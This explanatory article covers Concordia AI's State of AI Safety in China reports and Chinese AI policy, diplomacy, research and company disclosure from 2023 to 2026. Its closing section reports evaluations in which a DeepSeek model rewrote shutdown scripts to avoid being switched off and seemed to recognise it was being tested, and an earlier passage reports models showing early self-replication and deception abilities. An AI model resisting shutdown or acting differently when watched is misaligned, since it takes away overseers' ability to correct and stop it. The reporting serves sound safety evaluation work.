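# Concordia AI's "State of AI Safety in China" (2025) and what changed since the 2023 and 2024 editions

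## What is the report, and what had happened by the time of the 2025 edition?

*State of AI Safety in China* is a series of reports on how China's government, researchers, companies and policy experts deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes it in English, mainly for readers outside China. The first edition came out in October 2023, the second in May 2024, and the third in July 2025, half a year after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones.

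AI safety is the effort to prevent broad harm from AI systems, whether from accidents or misuse. The series focuses on the most serious cases, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

In 2017, China's government announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy (2025) describes the next few years, up to early 2020, as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Rules for chatbots and other public generative AI services followed in August 2023 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Concordia AI published the first edition of *State of AI Safety in China* two months later.

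Few people outside China had followed these changes closely. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI's founder, the host Nathan Labenz recalled recent policy discussions at a conference in Berkeley. Some participants, including technical staff of leading AI companies, assumed that China would never slow its AI development, or even that it did not care about safety. When Concordia AI started the series, it wrote in the first edition's executive summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, that international understanding of Chinese thinking and action on AI safety was limited and that it aimed to close the gap.

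### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI governance, according to *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). He then worked with AI organisations in both the US and China, which Concordia AI tries to connect. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2, and later helped the Beijing Academy of AI write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution.

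Concordia AI does more than publish research reports. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an independent social enterprise that wants the world to gain the benefits of AI and to prepare for catastrophic risks from the most capable systems. In the podcast interview, Tse divided its work into three areas: taking part in Chinese standards committees and advising government bodies, helping AI laboratories and companies write safety frameworks, and bringing Chinese and foreign experts together.

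Concordia AI's work with laboratories has produced two public frameworks. The first, published in July 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, sets out how developers should test for severe risks and when they should add safeguards or stop. The second, published in November 2026 with Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, is a companion framework for openly released models. Concordia AI also tests models itself. The forum post *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces its monitoring platform, which covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

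Its diplomatic work includes United Nations meetings and Track 2 dialogues, which are international talks without officials. Concordia AI reported that at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Tse called for an international consensus on "red lines", limits that AI systems must never cross. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of the 2025 edition, also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Thirty countries, the United Nations and the European Union supported that report. Concordia AI thus has unusual access to the people it writes about, but it also works with some of the institutions it surveys.

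### The three editions

The first edition was about 160 pages long and was published under the organisation's earlier name, Concordia Consulting. It came out shortly before the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the first international summit on the risks of the most capable AI, and Tse shared the report with other attendees. According to the second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI then briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind.

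The second edition, published on 14 May 2024, is a deck of 107 slides. Concordia AI said it was updating the report because the first edition had been well received and much had happened since October 2023. The chapters cover technical safety research, international governance, domestic governance, lab and company practices, expert views on the risks, and public opinion. For the research chapter, Concordia AI compiled a database of relevant papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to May 2024, and published it with the selection criteria.

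Gabriel Wagner, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse wrote the third edition. Concordia AI released it at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July, where China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the opening speech in 2025. The report covers developments from May 2024 to June 2025, starting where the second edition stopped, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the conference. The third edition came out fourteen months after the second, which came out seven months after the first. Some of the difference between the 2024 and 2025 editions therefore reflects only the longer period.

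Concordia AI also publishes a separate newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which covers many of the same events as they happen, often with a paragraph on their implications. The newsletter's judgements are not findings of the report. On 14 July 2026, Concordia AI announced on the newsletter's website a 2026 edition of the report, with an interactive companion site.

### What counts as frontier AI

Concordia AI limited the 2024 edition to risks from frontier AI, a focus it borrowed from the British summit. Frontier AI includes highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. Among general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 qualified, while GPT-3 narrowly missed the threshold. Concordia AI left out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because it considered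 them narrow systems with a low potential for harm.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and by mid-2025 almost any new general-purpose language model would have exceeded this boundary. A growing number of papers about "frontier" models can therefore partly reflect researchers switching to newer models, which brings their work into the survey's scope. Concordia AI also acknowledged that it had excluded many safety-relevant papers because they dealt with smaller models.

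The report excluded two large subjects. The first was lethal autonomous weapons, because Concordia AI wanted to keep to non-military risks. The report can therefore reveal little about how China's armed forces treat AI, which is a serious gap for anyone judging the country's conduct as a whole. The second was most of AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack by guarding a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour), its data, and the buildings where developers work. The report did cover security questions that are also safety questions, namely the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of models to withstand inputs that attackers design to mislead them.

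The 2025 edition covers much the same subjects. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that it maps the groups doing safety research and reviews surveys of public opinion. Zhang and colleagues use it as a source on what Chinese developers publish about their models' risks. All three topics had chapters in 2024. The numbers may still not be comparable between editions, because each count depends on exactly what it includes.

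### One Chinese term, two English words

Safety and security are harder to distinguish in Chinese because the word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either. The usual term for the field, 人工智能安全, combines it with the four characters for "artificial intelligence". Where the intended sense was unclear, Concordia AI translated the term in the 2024 edition as "AI safety/security". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, used the same form when translating the title of a 2025 report by a government-linked research institute.

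A translator's choice between "safety" and "security" can change what a Chinese document appears to be about. In February 2024 TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued requirements for companies that offer generative AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research institute, published a translation titled *Basic Safety Requirements*. Zhang and colleagues list the same document a second time in their references, as *Basic Security Requirements*.

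The national standard that grew out of this work names 31 risks in five categories, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* explains. The categories include violation of "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct. A good part of the standard concerns content security, which means keeping the output of models within China's legal and political limits on speech. An English reader might instead have expected the first title to introduce rules against dangerous accidents and the second to introduce rules against hackers.

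Concordia AI decides case by case how to translate 安全. In that same newsletter issue, it used "security" for the generative AI standards and "safety/security" for a government white paper on national security. Institutions also make their own choices when they pick an English name. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, according to a Carnegie Endowment study (2025), which literally means a "research network" for AI "development and safety/security", with development first. So when a Chinese official promises more attention to AI 安全, the official may mean loss of control, stolen data or forbidden speech, and readers can tell which only from the context.

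### DeepSeek-R1 and the Paris summit

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American reasoning model then available to the public. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights, run it and alter it. According to State of AI's *2025 report launch* (2025), an annual survey from an investment firm, DeepSeek and two other Chinese model families, Qwen and Kimi, had made open-weight models credible alternatives for reasoning and coding by October 2025. This gave foreigners a more direct interest in Chinese safety practice. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall released weights or see what people do with them, and that users can remove the safeguards. R1 also affected Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment observes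 that since its release China has put more weight on AI as a source of growth and on its spread through the economy, and has also begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely.

The second event was the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The British summit of 2023 had concentrated on dangers from the most advanced models. China attended and signed its Bletchley Declaration, which called for more research on frontier AI safety. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke there about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a stronger voice. The Paris programme gave much more attention to investment, jobs, access to AI and its environmental impact, in keeping with the change from "Safety" to "Action" in the summit's name. China signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined. Although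 the summits were turning to other subjects, Chinese institutions used the Paris meeting to present CnAISDA, a Chinese body for AI safety, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported.

Concordia AI's conclusions about the period were mixed. Tse said in the podcast interview that safety research had spread to about 31 groups, and the limited surveys available suggested that the Chinese public expected more good than harm from AI. But Zhang and colleagues report that most of the developers in the 2025 edition had published no results from evaluations of their models' risks. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, quotes the edition's conclusion that regulators relied on "campaign-style enforcement", which remained "selective and uneven".

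## What did it find about Chinese policy and diplomacy, and what had changed?

Between 2023 and 2025, China's leaders made AI safety a national priority and its diplomats regularly raised it abroad, but the binding rules changed much less. Audible's *China's AI Safety Evolution*, an unsigned description of a podcast about the 2025 edition, summarises Concordia AI's findings from that year. The table compares them with the findings of the two earlier editions.

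| Edition | Domestic governance | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Regulators did not use the algorithm registry, security reviews or ethics reviews against frontier risks, but could | Preference for UN forums |
| May 2024 | No new binding rules on frontier AI; a TC260 standard named long-term risks but set no measures against them | China signed the Bletchley Declaration and planned a dialogue with the US; 2 of 8 AI-focused dialogues were mainly about frontier safety |
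| July 2025 | AI safety a national priority; more standards, with plans to cover loss of control and risks to cybersecurity | Safety and support for developing countries as key themes; launch of CnAISDA |

### The rules already in place

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the second edition, Ng (2024) divided Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Most of the new attention to frontier risks has been in the less binding layers.

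Regulators could use the existing registry, where companies file information about their algorithms, to address frontier risks. Before a company can register a generative AI model, it must give the cyberspace regulators access to check how the model performs. Both the provincial and the national authorities must then approve it, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024. Officials could use the same access to test whether the model helps users make a biological weapon.

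The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* recorded no new binding rules on frontier AI in the six months before May 2024. Companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products since August 2023, under rules that the government had relaxed after industry criticised a strict first draft. Concordia AI saw the looser rules as a sign of official support for more capable models, though it noted that Chinese companies still faced compliance costs that most other countries did not impose. It found little new information on how companies and research institutes carried out ethics reviews.

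TC260's generative AI standard of February 2024 mentioned the frontier risks of deception, self-replication, and the use of AI in cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, but set no concrete measures against them. It set exact requirements for content security. Companies had to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% of those samples had to comply.

The TC260 document, which mentioned frontier risks, was a preparatory text for a full national standard. These risks are the main subject of Concordia AI's report, but the organization's newsletter reported that the drafters left them out of both the draft standard and the final version of April 2025. The final standard, which took effect in November 2025, is formally only a recommendation. In practice, companies have to follow it because they must submit supporting material, such as keyword lists and test datasets,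 when they register.

### A national priority

The 2024 edition found that top leaders had not publicly made AI safety a higher priority. That year's government work report promoted AI applications, and safety received only passing mentions around the annual legislative session. This had changed by the 2025 edition, whose description on Audible mentions increasingly prominent calls to reduce the risks. These included calls at the Third Plenum, a Communist Party meeting in July 2024 that sets long-term policy, and at a study session of the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials.

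The Third Plenum adopted a provision on AI safety oversight. Concordia AI expected the government to carry it out, but could not tell how, or whether it would speed up a national AI law. In April 2025 the Politburo held a session on AI, and the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, the government had never before said this of AI.

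The government also added AI safety to its emergency planning in February 2025, when it replaced its 2005 National Emergency Response Plan. The new plan, which covers how China prevents, responds to and recovers from major disasters, lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. But Concordia AI described no new duties for AI developers in its newsletter, such as running tests or reporting incidents, and wrote that detailed measures for frontier AI "remain to be seen".

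The plan also doesn't make clear which AI emergencies the government has in mind. The government's first white paper on national security, published in May 2025, called for systems to oversee and evaluate AI safety, but Concordia AI noted that it named no specific types of AI risk. In September 2025, TC260 issued a document that *AI Safety in China #23* described as a foundation for AI emergency response.

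### Plans for standards

The 2025 edition found that China's growing set of standards showed an intention to address severe risks. Concordia AI's newsletter gives examples from early 2025. In January, TC260 published a draft list of 24 current and future standards. TC260 planned new standards on loss of control, risk assessment and the safety of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). One proposed guide would cover guardrails against loss of control, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

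In March, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published its own draft plan for standards on topics including agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The committee aimed to finish the standards in two to three years.

These plans assigned work to the committees and required nothing of developers. Developers would have no standard to follow until the committees finished, and even then it would be voluntary unless regulators tied it to registration, as they did with the generative AI standard. The plans are evidence of what Chinese technical experts consider worth regulating, which is a weaker finding than a binding rule would be.

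Work on the standards has continued. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, in March 2026. A few days later, 15 months after the draft list, TC260 still listed guardrails among its priorities for the year, along with agent safety.

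Present-day problems still get much of the attention. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark, a common test for AI models, in response to concerns such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

### Three versions of the governance framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has developed faster than the standards. This non-binding guidance describes risks from AI and ways to reduce them. The first version appeared in September 2024, within the period the 2025 edition covers, and already included provisions on preventing a loss of human control.

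Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, says the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the work. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the new version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Sheehan and Singer called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treated the framework as a guide to how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks.

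Those experts do not all rank the risks alike. In one report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control. But it rated this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. An official who shares that view could support naming loss of control in a framework and still see no need for a law against it.

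Concordia AI's newsletter covered version 3.0 of the framework on 23 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. The framework had gone through three versions in two years, while the national AI law was still at the drafting stage.

### The national AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, announced in June 2023 that it was preparing a national AI law. The legislature, the National People's Congress, did not directly mention the law in its next two planning documents. In May 2024 the State Council again listed the law as "under preparations", so the 2024 edition described a law in development.

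By then two groups of legal scholars had published drafts of their own, one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other led by Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. Both drafts mainly promoted AI development. The 2024 edition also highlighted provisions relevant to safety, including licences for some risky models, a new government agency for AI, and special oversight of general-purpose models above an unspecified size. Neither draft was government policy, although officials from the internet regulator and the foreign ministry, among others, attended a meeting on Zhang's draft.

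Official language about an AI law became weaker in 2025. In March the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter that an overarching law "appears distant". In its plan for the year, published in May, the State Council no longer said that a draft law was on its way to the legislature, and referred instead to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI".

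Zhang argued in two newspaper essays that the approach was changing, not stalling. She expected the government to start by adding AI provisions to existing laws, such as the road traffic law, and passing small, targeted rules, with a comprehensive law to follow. Concordia AI largely agreed. Zhang knows the process well, but as the lead author of a draft law she also had a reason to present the delay as a strategy.

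Later events fit the first part of her account. In October 2025 China added a provision on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the provision is in the chapter on what the state will support and promote, and that it puts no new obligations on developers. But Chinese regulators can still pass strict rules when they see a present harm. The government has issued binding rules on AI companions, which forbid companies to offer minors a "virtual partner" or virtual family members, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

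China has not enacted the comprehensive law. In October 2026, more than three years after the announcement, Concordia AI's newsletter was still reporting on drafts by experts.

### Diplomacy before the 2025 edition

In the 2023 edition, Concordia AI found that China preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, where developing countries have more influence than at meetings of a few rich states. China kept this preference but added other channels. By May 2024 it had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit and joined more than 120 countries in sponsoring the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the US initiated. It had also issued a joint statement on AI with France.

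The most promising channel was a government dialogue with the US, which Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had agreed to in November 2023. The first meeting, in Geneva, was scheduled for the day the 2024 edition came out. Concordia AI saw hints that frontier safety would be on the agenda, but few details were public.

Unofficial talks had grown too. Concordia AI counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that focused on AI, but only two concentrated on frontier safety and governance. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and few were scientists or worked for AI companies.

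### A warning at Davos

On 21 January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders and its most senior official for science and technology, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a very likely but neglected danger. He promised that China would not take part in "reckless international competition" and compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that nobody can accelerate with confidence without them.

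The 2025 edition includes the "gray rhino" warning among its findings on diplomacy. The wording mattered, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, because Chinese leaders rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and when they did so in finance, government action tended to accompany it. But the speech also suited China's existing position. Chinese officials regularly call for cooperation while criticising American limits on technology exports, and a country facing such limits has an interest in a less competitive race.

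### CnAISDA

The Paris summit followed three weeks later. China had sent only a vice minister to the British summit, but it sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris as Xi's special representative. At a side event, a group of Chinese institutions announced CnAISDA.

Concordia AI named eight founding members:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
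- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Government-linked think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

Foreign AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study AI risks, sometimes including catastrophic ones. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, and its main function at launch was to represent China in talks with foreign counterparts. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a group of Chinese policy experts with international connections. After the British summit, they wanted a body that could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit China's political conditions, which put economic growth ahead of safety.

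CnAISDA's leaders are well known. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. The article also describes CnAISDA's resources as limited. When CnAISDA launched, Concordia AI could not establish what it was supposed to do inside China, how it related to the government or whether it could test models.

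At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, the head of a centre under China's economic planning agency, partly answered the question about the government. He said that the institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before, according to Concordia AI. CnAISDA also ran the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where it released an updated set of voluntary company commitments. This gave it a visible role at home, but no power to inspect a model or delay its release. People still disagree about whether CnAISDA is more than a symbol.

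### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

WAIC also produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, just after the period the 2025 edition covers. It contains 13 proposals. Those on safety are fairly specific and include shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise, a global system for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. The plan also backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance.

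Concordia AI doubted the plan's practical effect because the conference, not the central government, had issued it, and no agency was publicly responsible for carrying it out. Premier Li Qiang separately proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, but gave no timetable.

China's support for developing countries had produced more results. China and Zambia had founded a UN "Group of Friends" on the subject in 2024, and more than 70 countries and international organisations attended its second meeting in May 2025. China also ran training workshops for officials and experts from developing countries. This support is easier to deliver than safety because a workshop doesn't require agreement with a rival. Audible's summary of the 2025 edition describes both this work and safety as key themes of Chinese diplomacy.

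Xi gave the keynote speech at WAIC in July 2026, after two years in which the premier had represented the leadership. DigiChina's *Forum* examined the speech and two government initiatives from the conference, which took place amid disputes with the US over the security of frontier models.

### Talks with the United States

The 2024 dialogue between China and the US did not develop into regular talks. By May 2025, Concordia AI had written in its newsletter that the dialogue might have stalled, and that a new one between China and Britain could maintain contact with a major Western country. China and the US launched an AI dialogue again in May 2026, under Donald Trump.

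In September 2026 Xi visited Washington. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. Lee (2026) stressed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government had agreed to slow anything down. During the visit Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control", much as Wu Zhaohui had said at the British summit in 2023. Before the meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same.

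That month Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development through a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which would require Chinese cooperation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Ding had warned at Davos about reckless competition without committing China to stop competing.

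## What did it find about Chinese research and companies, and what had changed?

Chinese researchers published more work on frontier AI safety from one edition of the report to the next. Most Chinese companies still published little about the risks of their own models, though a few began to do more in 2026.

### How Concordia AI counts papers

For the database behind the 2024 edition, Concordia AI accepted a paper only if Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution and the research dealt with frontier models. It included preprints, which researchers post online before formal review, and sorted the papers by research direction. *The State of AI Safety in China* uses four main headings:

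- Alignment: controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society
- Robustness: helping systems withstand outside interference, such as inputs that attackers design to mislead them
- Monitoring: detecting dangerous abilities and explaining how models work inside
- Systemic safety: reducing wider risks, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes

Alignment was the most common research direction. Few of the papers counted dealt with interpretability, partly because much of that research uses models too small to qualify as frontier AI. China may therefore have had more interpretability research than the count shows.

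The 2024 edition gives two monthly averages. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives two later figures from the 2026 edition, each for a single month.

| Period | Papers | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 a month | Average |
| Following six months, to May 2024 | Nearly 15 a month | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
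| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

For 2025, Tse gave no monthly number. He wrote in Concordia AI's op-ed *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, which also appeared in Time, that the volume of frontier safety papers had more than doubled over the past year.

The 57 papers of April 2026 are almost four times the average of nearly 15 two years earlier, but this comparison may overstate growth because a single month can be unusually busy, for instance when many researchers finish papers before a conference deadline. Output rose by nearly 60% between the two single months, which is a fair measure of growth only if both were typical. The figures also leave out the total number of AI papers by Chinese researchers, so safety's share of Chinese AI research could have risen or fallen.

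### Research groups

Concordia AI counted 13 key research groups in its 2023 edition and 11 in 2024, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because it had raised its threshold. In 2024 a group qualified only if it included an "anchor" author of three or more frontier safety papers. Anchor authors are the last two or three people named on a paper, who have usually guided the research.

Concordia AI dropped five of the 13 groups because they had published too little relevant work since 2023. It merged two Tsinghua University groups because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant research at both. That left seven, and it added four new ones, for a total of 11. Meanwhile, Concordia AI's data showed that more Chinese groups were taking an interest in safety.

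Tse's figure for 2025 was about 31 groups, and EconoTimes gives 28 for the 2026 edition. The drop could again come from a change in the threshold. Even with a constant threshold, comparing editions can mislead, because groups can reach three papers more easily when everyone is publishing more or when an edition covers a longer period.

It is also not always obvious which groups are Chinese. The 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose relevant work came from researchers based in the United States.

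Most of the research takes place in established institutions. Of the 28 groups in the 2026 edition, 20 were at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. In a ChinaTalk newsletter essay cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" because philanthropy is limited and there are few full-time jobs. Foreign nonprofits can't easily fill the gap, since they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner.

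By May 2024 the government-funded National Natural Science Foundation of China was accepting applications for its first projects on value alignment, the effort to make models act according to human values. One call offered about $400,000 in total, and two of its six research directions concerned safety.

### Quality and use

Paper counts don't measure quality, so Concordia AI also looked at the anchor authors' careers. In eight of the 11 groups in 2024, at least one anchor author had received or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their field in a citation-based index, though not necessarily for work on safety. Concordia AI concluded that the groups were likely to produce high-quality research, but called these measures "incomplete and lagging".

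In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers had begun to test models for frontier risks as well as bias and offensive language. SALAD-Bench, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, included more than 200 questions on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical harm. Researchers at Tianjin University tested models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". FLAMES, another benchmark from the Shanghai laboratory, combined standard tests of harmlessness with tests of Chinese values such as harmony.

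Researchers can publish a good safety test that developers never use. Even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had created these two benchmarks, reported mainly performance results for its own model, InternLM2, and no safety benchmark results. The lab had tried to stop the model from earning high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted, but did not explain how it measured success.

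### What developers publish about their models

Two other Chinese developers described their safety measures in the months before the 2024 edition. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, explained how it used human feedback to train its ChatGLM models. Its definition of safety covered harmful, toxic and controversial content but not frontier risks. DeepSeek said in its DeepSeek-V2 paper that its ultimate goal was alignment with human values, but it did not discuss any tests against safety benchmarks.

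For the 2025 edition, Concordia AI reviewed 13 Chinese developers of frontier models and found that most had published no results from safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

Outside assessments of DeepSeek from the same period were poor. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failing grades in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). DeepSeek documented no safety testing before it released the weights of its later model V3.2, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

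A company may test a model without publishing the results. Regulators already receive some test material through registration, but most of it concerns content security, and they ask for less on frontier risks. In an interview summarised in the newsletter issue *ChinAI #351*, Zhang Linghan, the law professor who led work on one of the draft AI laws, explained that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

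Published results are also hard to compare, because each developer chooses its own tests and nobody outside the company has to check them. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives this as a reason for Concordia AI's own testing platform.

### Company commitments

In December 2024, Chinese AI companies made voluntary safety commitments through CAICT, a government-linked think tank. CnAISDA presented a revised version at WAIC in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers, the new text put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, did not endorse the revised version.

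Some Chinese companies had also signed international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. None had fulfilled them by the time of the AI Frontiers article, though companies elsewhere had a mixed record too.

Analysts disagree about how much the Chinese commitments have in common with Western ones. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes an analyst, Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the US. The project, which studies Chinese media and political language, supported dialogue on catastrophic risks but warned against reading too much into the similarities. It argued that the Communist Party's goals for AI limit what companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

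Many developers outside China have gone further and published a frontier safety policy. In it, a company names abilities that would make a model too dangerous to handle as usual, such as giving real help with biological weapons. It promises to test whether its models are close to having those abilities and says what it will do if they are. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with such policies. They include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

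### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

The closest Chinese equivalent in 2025 was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July. The Cognitive Revolution calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose frontier AI.

The laboratory also published a technical report that applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Claude and GPT. *Import AI 422*, an issue of a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarises the results. The models posed some real risk of helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They also showed early signs of more worrying abilities, such as copying themselves without human help, deceiving people and doing AI research. Reasoning models were generally more capable, which also made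 them less safe.

These tests brought Chinese practice closer to that of other countries. The laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese researchers had previously done little work on risks such as strategic deception. But the companies whose models the laboratory tested did not have to follow the framework.

### The picture in 2026

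The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. For nine of those 31, or 1.1% of all the models, the result was available by launch.

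SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 had some disclosure but no matching result. As with the 2025 edition's review, the companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

The 3.6% is a share of releases, so it can't be used to update Concordia AI's review of 13 developers. If a company tested its main model thoroughly and then released 20 minor versions without results, it would score badly in the SemiAnalysis count but could do well in a review of companies. The figure of nine releases is still a concern, because people deciding whether to use a new model need the results at launch, especially if it is an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

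DeepSeek has since allowed more outside scrutiny. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. DeepSeek paid a fee that the two had agreed in advance and that did not depend on the outcome.

Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's model with its predecessor and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight and closed models. It could help users find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It was substantially safer than the previous version.

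The model was much less safe without guardrails, the extra protections a company can put around a model when it runs the service itself. In 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% with them. Concordia AI urged caution about these results because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. When attackers kept adapting their methods to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points.

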